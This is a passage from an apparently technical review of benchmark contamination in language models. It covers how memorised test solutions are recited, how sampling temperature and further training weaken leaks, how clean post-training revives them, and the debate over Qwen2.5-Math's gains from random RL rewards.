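*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of a memorised passage's tokens, as in the earlier example of a 200-token solution, to define how easily the passage can be extracted. This product shrinks more slowly with length if the model gives later tokens higher probabilities.

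Schaeffer and colleagues found that in most of their models the loss at position t in the text was well described by

loss(t) = E + A × t^(−α)

The constant E (different from the floor in the scaling law above) is the loss that remains however many tokens the model processes. The second term starts at A and shrinks as the model processes more tokens. It would shrink in a contaminated model because each further token of a memorised solution makes it clearer which solution it is. The exponent α sets how fast the term shrinks.

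Because each loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, multiplying the probabilities is the same as adding up the losses and taking the exponential of minus the total. Replacing the sum with an integral from 1 to T gives the probability of getting through T tokens without an error:

P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − A/(1 − α) × (T^(1−α) − 1))

Three invented sets of values show how differently this can behave:

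| Values | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.05, A = 0 | 39% | 0.7% | about 2 in a billion |
| E = 0, A = 0.1, α = 0.5 | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| E = 0, A = 0.5, α = 1.5 | 46% | 41% | 39% |

With E = 0.05 and A = 0, the model gives every correct token a probability of about 95%. The risk of an error is the same at every token, so the chance of reciting a solution without a mistake falls exponentially with its length. Such a model might occasionally recite a short solution but would almost never finish a long one.

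When E = 0, A = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the model improves from 90% on the first token to 99% on the hundredth. The risk at each token keeps falling, but too slowly for the total risk to level off, so the chance of finishing still goes to zero, though more slowly.

With α = 1.5, nearly all the risk is at the start. The first token has a probability of only 61%, the tenth already has 98%, and by the hundredth the model is almost certain. The total loss can never exceed 1, so the probability levels off near 37%, which is 1/e. If the model gets through the opening, it will probably recite the rest, however long it is. (The dividing line is α = 1. There the formula needs a logarithm, and with E = 0 it becomes a power law, P(T) = T^(−A).)

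Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish three regimes, "exponential decoherence", "brittle memorization" and "deterministic lock-in", and these cases seem to match them. However, the text and captions of their study are inconsistent about which curve goes with which number of copies. One caption describes an exponential decline with many copies and an approximate power law with fewer. The formula suggests the reverse, since more copies should push the residual loss E towards zero, and E makes the decline exponential. A possible explanation is that scores with few copies have little to do with recall. The few problems that such a model gets right may simply be easy ones, which tend to have short solutions.

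Scores fell as solutions became longer, and the trend was consistent in the 153M and 344M models. *Causally Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Benchmarks*, an earlier workshop version of the study, reports that models need more copies of the test set to reach the same score on problems with longer solutions.

The position formula fails at both extremes. In the smallest clean model, with 34 million parameters, the loss rises along the text, probably because the model cannot use so much context. In the 344M model with 3,162 copies, the loss is only about 0.001 per token for most of the text, then rises sharply near the end. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the rise to the longest solutions, which the model has memorised less well. All 5,000 solutions contribute to the average at the first token, but only the 100 longest reach token 800.

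Even if the formula fitted the losses perfectly, it would underestimate the benchmark score for two reasons. It describes an average solution, but some solutions are memorised much better than others and supply most of the correct answers. It also gives the chance of reciting a solution exactly, but a model can reach the correct final answer with slightly different wording.

Length should matter less when the leaked label is shorter than a full solution. If a web page lists only the final answers to competition problems, the model has just a few tokens to memorise for each, as in a multiple-choice test. Memorising them may not help if the evaluator prompts the model to write out its working first, because it may never reach the point where the memorised answer would follow.

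### Sampling breaks the recital

The formula assumes that the model picks tokens according to their probabilities, as it does at a temperature of 1. At any other temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes the most likely token more likely when τ is below 1 and less likely when τ is above 1.

In the earlier example of a 200-token solution with 99% probability per token, the model had a 13% chance of reproducing the solution exactly at a temperature of 1. Suppose a single other token has the remaining 1% at each step. At a temperature of 0.5, the correct token's probability rises to 99.99%, and the chance of an exact reproduction rises to 98%. At 1.5, the chance is about 0.01%. The model has memorised the same thing in each case. If the remaining 1% is spread over many tokens, which is more realistic, high temperatures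 reduce the chance even further.

Temperature zero can also hide how uncertain a model is, because the software always picks the top-ranked token, however improbable. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives the extreme example of a 50-token passage in which the first token has a probability of 99% and each of the other 49 has a probability of only 1% but still ranks first. The model produces this passage every time at temperature zero, but with ordinary sampling the probability is about 10 to the power of −98.

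In models trained on around 1,000 copies of the test set, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced MATH scores by a factor of up to 40. With fewer than 10 copies, scores were very low to begin with and fell by about a factor of 2. Across the full range of temperatures Schaeffer and colleagues tested, many models' scores fell from nearly 100% to less than 1%. Above a temperature of 1, the loss on the test set no longer had much relationship with the score.

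Raising the sampling temperature reduces accuracy more when solutions are longer. In the largest model trained with 316 copies of the test set, raising it from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Two evaluators using different temperatures could therefore get very different estimates of how inflated the same model's score is. This problem does not arise on multiple-choice tests scored from the probabilities of the options.

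Schaeffer and colleagues suggest using this effect to test for leaks without access to the training data, by varying the temperature and checking whether the score collapses. They argue that reasoning survives random sampling because a correct solution can be written in many ways, while reciting a particular text requires its exact wording. The argument is plausible, but their experiment includes no model that can solve MATH problems without leaked answers, so the contaminated scores can't be compared with a high score from a clean model. Using the test would require knowing how much a capable clean model's score drops at the same temperature. The test could also miss a leak in a capable model, which may recover from a wrong token by working out the remaining steps and so keep much of its inflated score when the temperature rises.

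## How a pre-training leak fades as training goes on

The models in the MATH experiment trained on only 20 tokens per parameter, and copies of the test set appeared in their training data until the end. Developers usually train released models for much longer, so a model may process a great deal of ordinary text after the last leaked question. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of the inflation remains by then.

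They trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, and added questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, to the training data. Each question appeared with its correct answer, worded exactly as in the test, at random positions in the data. They split the questions into groups with the same mix of benchmarks so that they could compare different amounts of repetition within a single run. The model saw each question 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, depending on its group. They kept another 10,000 questions out of the training data.

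Inflation here is a model's score on a leaked group of questions minus its score on the unseen group. This measure works only if leaking one question does not help the model answer another, but the benchmarks contained many near-duplicates. One HellaSwag item, for example, is another item with an extra sentence at the end. Bordt and colleagues removed thousands of these, including almost half of the 16,113 PIQA questions. They then tested a heavily contaminated model that scored above 97% on the leaked questions. It scored 42.2% on the unseen questions, against 41.9% for a model trained without any leak. The leaked questions therefore gave about zero help on the unseen ones, and practically all of the inflation was over-estimation.

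With 20 tokens per parameter, the leaks added this many percentage points:

| Model | Score on unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 42.2% | +5.9 | +14.7 | +38.5 | +54.2 |
| 350M | 44.7% | +11.0 | +25.2 | +44.5 | +50.8 |
| 774M | 49.2% | +15.6 | +32.1 | +43.8 | +46.9 |
| 1.6B | 52.1% | +15.6 | +30.3 | +39.8 | +43.3 |

Four copies had a clear effect on every model, whereas ten copies of the MATH test set had almost none. At 144 copies, all four models scored between 95% and 97% on the leaked questions, so the larger models gained less only because they started higher.

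Bordt and colleagues infer from the four-copy result that a single copy of each question might raise the 774M model's score by as much as 3 points, even though 10,000 questions would then make up only 0.003% of its training tokens. They did not measure this properly, but in preliminary runs single copies often added one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

### After the last copy

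The "Chinchilla" rule, named after a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, sets the standard length of a training run at 20 tokens per parameter. For the 124M model, that is 2.5 billion tokens. Bordt and colleagues spread 12 copies of the leaked test data through increasingly long runs of this model. Inflation was 18 points at twice the standard length and indistinguishable from zero at 15 times.

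To see what happens once the copies stop, the researchers trained another 124M model and leaked the questions only between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The gap in loss between leaked and unseen questions peaked at the end of the leak and then shrank quickly. After one standard length of clean text, all four doses still inflated the score. After five standard lengths, or 12.5 billion tokens, the model did not score significantly higher on any leaked group than on the unseen questions, even the group with 144 copies.

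Bordt and colleagues describe the leaked questions as completely forgotten. But their smallest groups had 2,000 questions, so chance alone could produce differences of about 2.4 points either way (95% range), and they could have missed a remaining score gain of a point or two.

A larger replication gave a less clear result. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, seven times its standard training length, and again leaked one set of questions early. Most of the effect faded, but after five more standard lengths the 4-copy and 144-copy groups still had a significant advantage, while the groups in between did not. They suspect that the 4-copy result comes from systematic differences between the groups of questions. If so, the same differences could be hiding or exaggerating small remaining effects in the other groups,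 so the exact point at which a leak's effect disappears is uncertain.

The later text also has to be new for the leak's effect to disappear. In a variant of the 124M experiment, the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens after the leak, and the gap in loss settled above zero.

To test bigger models, Bordt and colleagues took unfinished checkpoints of OLMo, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted four copies of each of four benchmarks into the training data. This raised the 7B model's accuracy by 17 points on average. After 25,000 more updates (13% of its remaining training, and less than one standard length), 87% of the gain had disappeared. Scores on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy (school science questions) were back to their clean levels, while about 2 points of the gain remained on HellaSwag and PIQA.

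The 1B model lost 96% of its gain after 1% of its remaining training. Its forgetting curve matched the 7B model's when Bordt and colleagues stretched it by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the two models' sizes. In these two models, the number of tokens needed to forget a leak grew in proportion to the number of parameters. A very large model could therefore need trillions of tokens to forget a leak that a small model forgets in a few billion.

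### What later updates do to earlier ones

When a model trains on a leaked question, the update adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to make the correct answer more probable. The next update adjusts the same weights to predict other text better, whatever the effect on the leaked question, so it tends to undo a little of the earlier change. Training on another copy of the question would restore what was lost, but without one, thousands of unrelated updates gradually overwrite the change.

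Weight decay adds to this. It is a common setting that multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each update. If the learning rate is γ and the weight-decay setting is λ, that number is 1 − γλ. By the end of training at step T, the change made at step t has shrunk by the factor

w = (1 − γₜ₊₁λ) × (1 − γₜ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

The final weights are the sum of all the updates, each multiplied by its own w, plus whatever remains of the random starting values. Since 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), Bordt and colleagues can put a bound on how long an update lasts. The factor w is at most ε once the number of later updates reaches

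log(1/ε) / (λ × average learning rate)

Wei and colleagues trained their HUBBLE models with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from 0.0004 to 0.00004, averaging about 0.00022. At these settings, an update shrinks to 1% of its original size after roughly 210,000 later updates. The runs on 500 billion tokens had 238,500 updates, so the earliest ones had almost vanished by the end. The runs on 100 billion tokens had 48,000 updates, so even the first one kept about 35% of its size.

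The bound covers only an update's direct contribution to the weights. An early leak also changes the model that all later updates start from, and this indirect effect could in principle outlast the direct one. Bordt and colleagues therefore compared the factor w with actual forgetting by continuing to train their contaminated 124M model with four different weight-decay settings. Stronger decay made the model forget sooner, and in every case the gap in loss closed faster than w shrank.

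If this holds for larger models, w gives a cautious estimate of what they have forgotten, and it can be calculated from the training settings alone. For OLMo-7B, updates from the first 40% of training decay to practically nothing by the end. For Llama 3 405B, Meta's open model with 405 billion parameters, the same is true of the first 10%, assuming a weight decay of 0.1. Bordt and colleagues conclude that both models have probably forgotten the data from those periods. They extrapolated from a model about three thousand times smaller than Llama 3 405B, and their result does not establish whether Llama 3 405B would forget a leak from the other 90% of its training.

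Weight decay is not essential for forgetting. When Bordt and colleagues switched it off, most of the inflation still faded, but more slowly, and the 144-copy group kept a significant advantage after five more standard training lengths. Training on new text can evidently overwrite much of the leak's effect by itself.

### The same leak in 7 billion and in 15 trillion tokens

These results seem to conflict with the finding that a single copy of a test set can measurably change a model. *The Contamination Paradox* reconciles them by measuring the size of a leak as its share of all training tokens. In its account, how strongly a given share affects a model depends on the model's size.

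One copy of the MATH test set made up one in every 5,000 of the 344M model's 7 billion training tokens. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, the same 1.4 million tokens would make up about one in 11 million, and it would take about 2,140 copies to reach the same share. One copy planted in a small experiment is therefore a much larger share of the training data than one copy accidentally included in a large run.

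In the table above, the larger model's greater capacity more than offset the dilution of the leaked questions. The 1.6B model trained on about 13 times as many tokens as the 124M model, so four copies of a question made up about one thirteenth as large a share of its training data. Those four copies still raised its score by nearly 16 points, compared with 6 for the 124M model.

The share also does not show how often each item recurs. A leak of 1.4 million tokens could be all 5,000 MATH problems once, or 50 of them 100 times each. The model would memorise those 50 problems far better in the second case, but the leak could affect at most 1% of the test. For a single question, the number of training tokens between one copy and the next is more informative.

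In the MATH study, Schaeffer and colleagues also directly varied the test copies' share of the training data. They kept the number of copies fixed and trained models for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the standard length, using fresh web text for the extra training. Without a leak, longer training lowered the loss on the MATH test set. With a heavy leak, it raised the loss, because the copies became a smaller part of the data. The optimiser used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot explain the result.

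The number of copies at which extra training began to hurt fell from 32 in the 34M model to one in the 93M model. Schaeffer and colleagues take this to mean that larger models lose the advantage of a leak more readily. Another possibility is that the larger model had gained more from each copy. At the standard length, 32 copies are 6.6% of the 34M model's training tokens, while one copy is less than 0.1% of the 93M model's. The 93M model must still have learned something from that one copy, or diluting it could not have made the loss worse. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a given number of copies reduced the loss proportionally more in larger models, which supports this explanation.

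The result shows that longer training can erode what a model has learned from a leak faster than it improves the model's general ability to predict mathematical text. Because the crossing point is measured in loss, the result does not show that inflated scores fall.

### Early and late leaks

A leak's effect depends on when it occurs in the run, even if its share of the training data is the same. Wei and colleagues trained six 1B models on 100 billion tokens each, and confined the inserted texts (test questions, book passages, biographies and others) to one half or one quarter of the run. Models trained on the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end, while models trained on them only in the last quarter had memorised more than a model trained on them throughout.

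Wei and colleagues tested checkpoints every 2,000 updates on passages and sentences inserted 256 times. Memorisation rose while the texts were appearing, peaked at the last copy and then declined. After a leak in the first quarter of training, about 75 billion tokens remained, a little over three standard training lengths for a model of this size. The decline is broadly consistent with the result for the 124M model, which had forgotten 144 copies after five standard lengths.

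The HUBBLE settings also help separate the two causes of forgetting, weight decay and overwriting. By the formula for w, weight decay would have left about a third to a half of each update from the first quarter of training in the final weights. The models had still forgotten the texts, so overwriting must have caused a large part of the forgetting.

Evidence on late leaks is less consistent. Bordt and colleagues scattered copies of test questions at random through training, so the copies of some questions fell mostly early, some mostly late, and some evenly across the run. Evenly spread copies inflated scores most, late ones less, and early ones least. In the translation experiment, scattered copies also inflated scores more than a single late batch did, but Wei and colleagues found more memorisation in the last quarter. The experiments differ in how tightly the copies were bunched, which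 may explain the conflicting results. In all three, early leaks had the smallest effect.

Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early in training. A developer can do that with texts known to be risky, but not with test questions that nobody has noticed. Developers also commonly save their most carefully selected data for the end of pre-training, and if that data includes leaked questions, their effect fades least.

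### Leaks that are neither rare nor early

The experiments suggest that very long training makes a leak harmless if the number of copies is small and fixed, or if the leak ends early and enough new text follows it. Leaks from the web may not meet either condition, because shuffling spreads them through the whole run and a larger crawl may contain more copies.

Bordt and colleagues searched 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu for their benchmark questions and found no significant overlap for most of them. Some questions, mainly from MMLU, ARC-Easy and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), closely matched text there, usually fewer than ten times each. Even one match per 100 billion tokens would become 150 in 15 trillion tokens if the rate stayed the same, so the question's share of the training data would not fall. Removing duplicate documents would help with copies of the same page, but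 not with different pages that quote the same question.

A leak that continues throughout a long run can still raise scores a lot when there are many copies. Bordt and Pawelczyk also spread leaked questions across their whole run. At seven times the standard length, four copies added about 1 point, but 144 copies added 19.

The largest models also don't train the longest relative to their size. OLMo-7B trained for 17.5 times its standard length, while Llama 3 405B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, less than twice its standard length of 8.1 trillion. If forgetting slows in proportion to size, as it did between OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, a 405B model would need about 40 trillion more tokens to forget 144 copies as thoroughly as the 124M model did. Smaller leaks should fade sooner, but a leak in the second half of a 15-trillion-token run might not have time to fade.

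In the translation experiment, an early leak was still inflating scores at the end of training. The 8B model had trained for only about twice the standard length.

Llama 3's scores also show some sign of inflation, even after training on 15 trillion tokens. Bordt and colleagues cite its developers' estimate that contamination may have raised scores by up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag. Such estimates are weaker evidence than a planted leak, because they compare questions that overlap with the training data to questions that do not, and the overlapping ones may simply be easier.

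These experiments don't cover every kind of leak either. Bordt and colleagues planted only exact copies of multiple-choice questions, partly because they thought models this small would make little use of reworded ones. They also tested only base models, straight after next-token training. Most people use models that have gone through post-training, which can bring back the effect of a faded leak.

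## How clean post-training brings a faded leak back

A base model that no longer scores higher on a leaked test may still retain something from the leak. To test this, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, gave contaminated models and their clean twins the same post-training, which contained no test items, and compared their scores again.

The experiments started from four released base models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion and 4 billion. Each model had two runs of continued pre-training on 25 billion tokens, one with a leak and one without. About 59% of the tokens came from educational web pages, 15% from code and 26% from mathematics problems with worked solutions. In preliminary runs, training on web text alone had made the models much worse at mathematics and code.

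The leak consisted of five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets, scattered through the first 2 billion tokens and written in the same prompt format as the later evaluation. The more than 23 billion tokens that followed contained no test items.

Each resulting model then went through SFT and, in a separate run, GRPO, using training sets for the same tasks. On GSM8K, SFT trained the model to reproduce worked solutions. In GRPO, the model wrote 16 answers to each question and earned 2 points for each answer that gave the right number, plus smaller rewards for correct formatting. On code, most of the GRPO reward depended on how many tests the program passed. The two methods ran for about the same number of updates.

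### A gap that closes and reopens

The contaminated Qwen2.5-1.5B model scored well above its clean counterpart while training on the leaked data, especially on MBPP. The lead then shrank to nearly zero by the end of the 25 billion tokens. At that point, the other contaminated models showed no consistent difference from their clean counterparts either.

After post-training, the gap reopened. The contaminated models outscored their twins by more than 2 points on GSM8K and MBPP, except for Qwen2.5-0.5B after SFT on GSM8K. The largest gap was 4 points, also in Qwen2.5-0.5B. In every other model, SFT produced a larger gap than GRPO. (The code results cover only the larger models, because the smaller ones' scores were too noisy.)

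To find out how much of this was over-estimation, Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the models on GSM-Plus, which consists of edited GSM8K questions, and on HumanEval, neither of which had leaked. After SFT, the gap had grown on the leaked tests but had hardly changed on these two. After GRPO, it had grown on both kinds of test, though less on the unleaked ones.

For mathematics, they combine the two gaps into one number:

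d = (GSM8K contaminated − GSM8K clean) − (GSM-Plus contaminated − GSM-Plus clean)

The over-estimation, d, rose with model size in the base models and after SFT. After GRPO, it fell with size and became negative, which means that the leak had helped more on GSM-Plus than on the leaked questions. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that larger models recall more of the leak after SFT, while GRPO lets them turn more of it into general skill.

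Training on clean data may bring back a gap that had closed because the contaminated model still gives slightly higher probabilities than its clean twin to the right steps on leaked problems. Before post-training, this difference may have little effect on scores because both models often fail for other reasons, such as running on past the answer or writing it in the wrong form. Post-training would remove those failures in both models, and the difference would then start to affect some answers. This explanation would fit the MATH experiment, where a small leak changed the loss long before it changed the score. Comparing the twins' losses on the leaked items just before post-training would test it, but Kocyigit and Yildirim report only scores.

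The 23 billion tokens also gave the leak less time to fade than it might seem. At 20 tokens per parameter, they amount to 2.3 standard training lengths for the 0.5B model, but only 0.8 for the 1.5B model and 0.3 for the 4B model. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, a 124M model needed up to five standard lengths to lose its advantage. Kocyigit and Yildirim also kept the learning rate at a low, fixed value, typical of the end of pre-training, so each later update could overwrite only a little. Their result shows that a leak can persist after the gap in scores has closed, but not that a thoroughly forgotten leak would return.

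### Whether 2 to 4 points is more than noise

At 50% accuracy, chance differences between two models' scores fall within 3.8 points either way on GSM8K 95% of the time, and within about 6 points on the usual 500-problem MBPP test split. These ranges and Kocyigit and Yildirim's error bars come from the same formula, which treats the two scores as independent.

That makes the error bars too wide in one respect, because twins tend to miss the same questions. If their scores correlate at 0.5, the ranges shrink to about 2.7 points on GSM8K and 4.4 on MBPP. The choice of questions could then still explain a 2-point gap on either test, but would be unlikely to explain a 4-point gap on GSM8K.

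In another respect, the error bars are too narrow because they leave out random variation between training runs. Each comparison involves two continued pre-training runs and two post-training runs. In *Tulu 3*, changing only the random seed moved a 70B model's average score by up to 2.6 points, but moved an 8B model's by far less.

The best evidence for a real effect is that nearly all the gaps favour the contaminated model. But the SFT and GRPO results for each model come from the same pair of pre-trained checkpoints, so there are only four independent pairs. Even if the leak had no effect, all four would favour the contaminated model by chance one time in 16.

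The evidence for a contrast between SFT and GRPO is weaker than the evidence that the gap returns. It depends partly on HumanEval, where chance differences can reach 11 points, or about 8 if the twins' scores correlate at 0.5. GSM-Plus is a closer match in difficulty, but its questions are edited versions of the leaked ones, so a gain there could come partly from remembering the originals. The claim about model size compares d, which combines four scores, across four models from two families.

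SFT and GRPO also used different prompts. The SFT examples had the same layout as the leaked copies and the final test: a question, a cue to think step by step, and a solution. The GRPO prompts asked for reasoning and answer inside special tags. SFT may therefore have uncovered more of the leak because it trained the model on the exact format of the leaked copies. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the shared evaluation prompt contributed to the gains after GRPO. An experiment with the same prompt for both methods would show how much of the difference comes from the training method.

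### Fine-tuning that weakens a leak

SFT had a different effect in the MATH study. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their contaminated models on MATH's training problems, using the same format as the leaked copies, and measured the loss on the test set. SFT lowered the loss in models with fewer than 10 copies of the test set in their pre-training data, made no difference at 10 copies, and raised the loss above 10.

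To find out why, they measured the loss on MATH problems with changed numbers, which the models had never seen. SFT lowered this loss in 14 of 17 conditions, by as much as 2.8. If the loss is an average per token, a drop of 2.8 makes the typical correct token about 16 times as probable. The models were getting better at predicting solutions in general while forgetting the ones they had memorised, and after a heavy leak the forgetting had the larger effect.

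Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a drop in test accuracy after SFT may be a good sign, because it could mean the leak's effect is fading. But they measured loss here, and a model whose loss rises from 0.01 to 0.05 per token might still recite many solutions. A drop in accuracy could also mean fine-tuning has damaged the model's general ability. Testing on altered problems, as they did, helps tell these cases apart.

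The results look opposed partly because the two studies make different comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues compare a contaminated model with itself before SFT, while Kocyigit and Yildirim compare it with a clean twin that has had the same SFT. Suppose SFT raises a contaminated model's loss from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers its clean twin's from 3.6 to 2.6. The leak's effect has weakened, but the contaminated model's loss is still far lower than its twin's.

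The code experiment by Yang and colleagues shows the same pattern in scores. Extensive clean fine-tuning erased their contaminated GPT-2 model's advantage on Java-to-C# translation by raising the clean version's score by 10 points and lowering the contaminated version's by 4. They attribute this to the amount of new training on the task, which outweighed what the model had kept from the leak.

The main difference is probably how strong the leak still is when fine-tuning begins. In the MATH experiment, copies of the test set appeared until the end of pre-training, so the heavily contaminated models could still recite solutions when SFT started, and their advantage could shrink a lot. In the experiment with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, the advantage had already faded to about zero, so it could hardly shrink further.

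The amounts leaked also differed widely. At roughly 200 tokens per item, five copies of GSM8K come to about 1.3 million tokens, or 0.005% of the 25 billion. Ten copies of the MATH test set made up 0.2% of the largest model's training tokens and 2% of the smallest's. Both the number of copies and the share of tokens put the GSM8K leak in the range where Schaeffer and colleagues found that SFT lowers the test loss.

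A larger model can do more with a partial memory. The 344M model in the MATH experiment had to recall nearly the whole solution, but a 1.5B or 4B model can solve many grade-school problems by itself. A faint memory of one step may be enough for it to solve a problem it would otherwise have failed, even if the wording of its answer no longer matches the reference solution. Accuracy could then improve while the loss on that solution rises.

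Schaeffer and colleagues point to another difference between the studies. They leaked the test set during pre-training from random weights, whereas the other study continued pre-training finished models. This could matter because finished models already have the skills that make a leaked solution useful, and because a low learning rate limits how much later training overwrites.

Nobody has yet separated these factors. That would take models that can already do some mathematics, several doses of the same leak, and a comparison of loss and accuracy with otherwise identical models trained without the leak, before and after SFT.

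### Qwen2.5 and the first part of a question

The clean twins in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 experiment were not trained on the planted copies, but they may have been exposed to other leaked test material. They started from released models whose developers do not publish their training data, and Qwen2.5 appears to have already been trained on several mathematics tests. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this from larger Qwen2.5 models tested on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH test set.

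They cut each question off partway and let the model continue at temperature zero. In one example, the prompt ended after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The rest of the question was about 2^24 being a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B completed it word for word, then gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's model of similar size, generated a different question.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version trained on additional mathematics, the results in percent were:

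| Benchmark | Questions | Rest of question reproduced exactly from the first 60% | Correct answer, full question | Correct answer, first 60% | Correct answer, first 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 41.2 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 53.0 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

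AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions. The last two rows contain problems published after Qwen2.5's release. Given the same beginnings, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 3.8% of the MATH-500 questions and none of the questions in the other rows.

Comparing the two AIME years is especially useful because their questions are similar in style. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 questions from 2024 and none from 2025, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. LiveMathBench problems are harder for the model, but difficulty should have little effect on whether it can reproduce a question's wording.

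Wu and colleagues contrast Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 53.6% on partial questions with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but the instruction-tuned version of Llama is a fairer comparison. The base model answered only 1.6% of the full questions correctly in this setup, so its score could hardly fall when they cut the questions short. The instruction-tuned version scored 43.6% on full questions and 15.0% on the first 60%, so it kept about a third of its score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept three quarters.

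The results don't show how many points the leak added to the score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 4 questions correctly on the leaked AIME year and 5 on the new one. When Wu and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled answers per question, the model scored higher on the leaked year, 18.3% against 6.9%. Neither comparison measures inflation well, because each year has only 30 problems and the two years may not be equally hard.

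Post-training can hide this kind of evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3, the next generation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the 8B base model reproduced the rest for 32.0% of them and the 14B base model for 43.6%. The post-trained versions did so for only 5.8% and 7.4%, close to the figure for Llama 3.1 8B. But the post-trained 8B model answered 21.4% of these incomplete questions correctly. An auditor who tested only the post-trained model for memorised question text could easily have missed the leak.

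Wu and colleagues did not test whether the smaller Qwen2.5 models had also seen GSM8K. If those models had, they would probably have learned less from five more copies than a model that had never seen the benchmark. The gaps that Kocyigit and Yildirim measured would then be smaller than those a first leak would cause.

### Reinforcement learning with wrong rewards

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning (RL) raised Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or incorrect. The same training did little for several other model families. One interpretation was that RL mainly draws out reasoning ability a model already has, so the accuracy of the rewards hardly matters.

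Wu and colleagues reproduced the gains and found that part of them came from how researchers had measured the starting score. They had used a chat template, the fixed markers that surround a user's message, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that had not been trained to use it. The model scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. Much of the apparent improvement was the model getting used to the format and returning to a score it could already reach.

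They then repeated the training on problems that could not have leaked. A program generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each length and tested it on 300. Exact answers were often long decimals, so accurate rewards were based on how close the model's answer was to the correct one. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on 5-step problems, and these faded on 10-step problems. Inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

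Wu and colleagues conclude that wrong rewards help on MATH-500 because they lead the model to retrieve memorised answers. They attribute this to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO that stops rewarding a change once a token's new probability differs too much from its old one, often by more than 20%. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping does not limit increases. Random rewards would thus tend to strengthen tokens that are already very likely, including those that make up memorised answers.

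Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of retrieval inside the model. As training with incorrect rewards went on, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at predicting the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text, including the questions. Llama and OLMo got worse at both. The researchers traced the effect to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or suppress it by changing the activity of particular neurons there. However, they treated every question that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, and some of those may have changed only because the model had learned the format.

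Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that leaks explain the gains from random rewards. Random rewards also helped QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. With clipping switched off, the Llama model's MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps before training became unstable, so clipping can't be essential. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose training data may well have included the test, did not improve in the same way. They argue that the effect depends on how strong the model is on the training problems, because random rewards do less harm when most of its attempts are already correct.

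The failure of the 1.5B model is good evidence that a leak alone is not enough to produce such gains. The evidence that they can occur without a leak is weaker, because Chen and colleagues say that both the Llama base model and its teacher model show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The arithmetic experiment does not settle the question either, because novelty is not the only difference between random arithmetic and competition problems.

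The original claim about reasoning has still lost most of its support. The template accounts for part of the gain, the model could reproduce more than half of the test questions from their openings, and training with wrong rewards did not reliably improve performance on new arithmetic. To show that a training method improves reasoning, researchers would need to find gains on problems newer than the model, preferably in more than one model family.

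## Test answers in fine-tuning data

In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments, the test answers were in the pre-training data and the fine-tuning data was clean. Test answers can also get into the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set, where the model trains on them in almost the same form as in the test, with the question as the prompt and the answer as the response. A thousand test questions also make up a tenth of a 10,000-example set, which is one reason a few copies have a large effect.

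### Six benchmarks in a set of 13,735 examples

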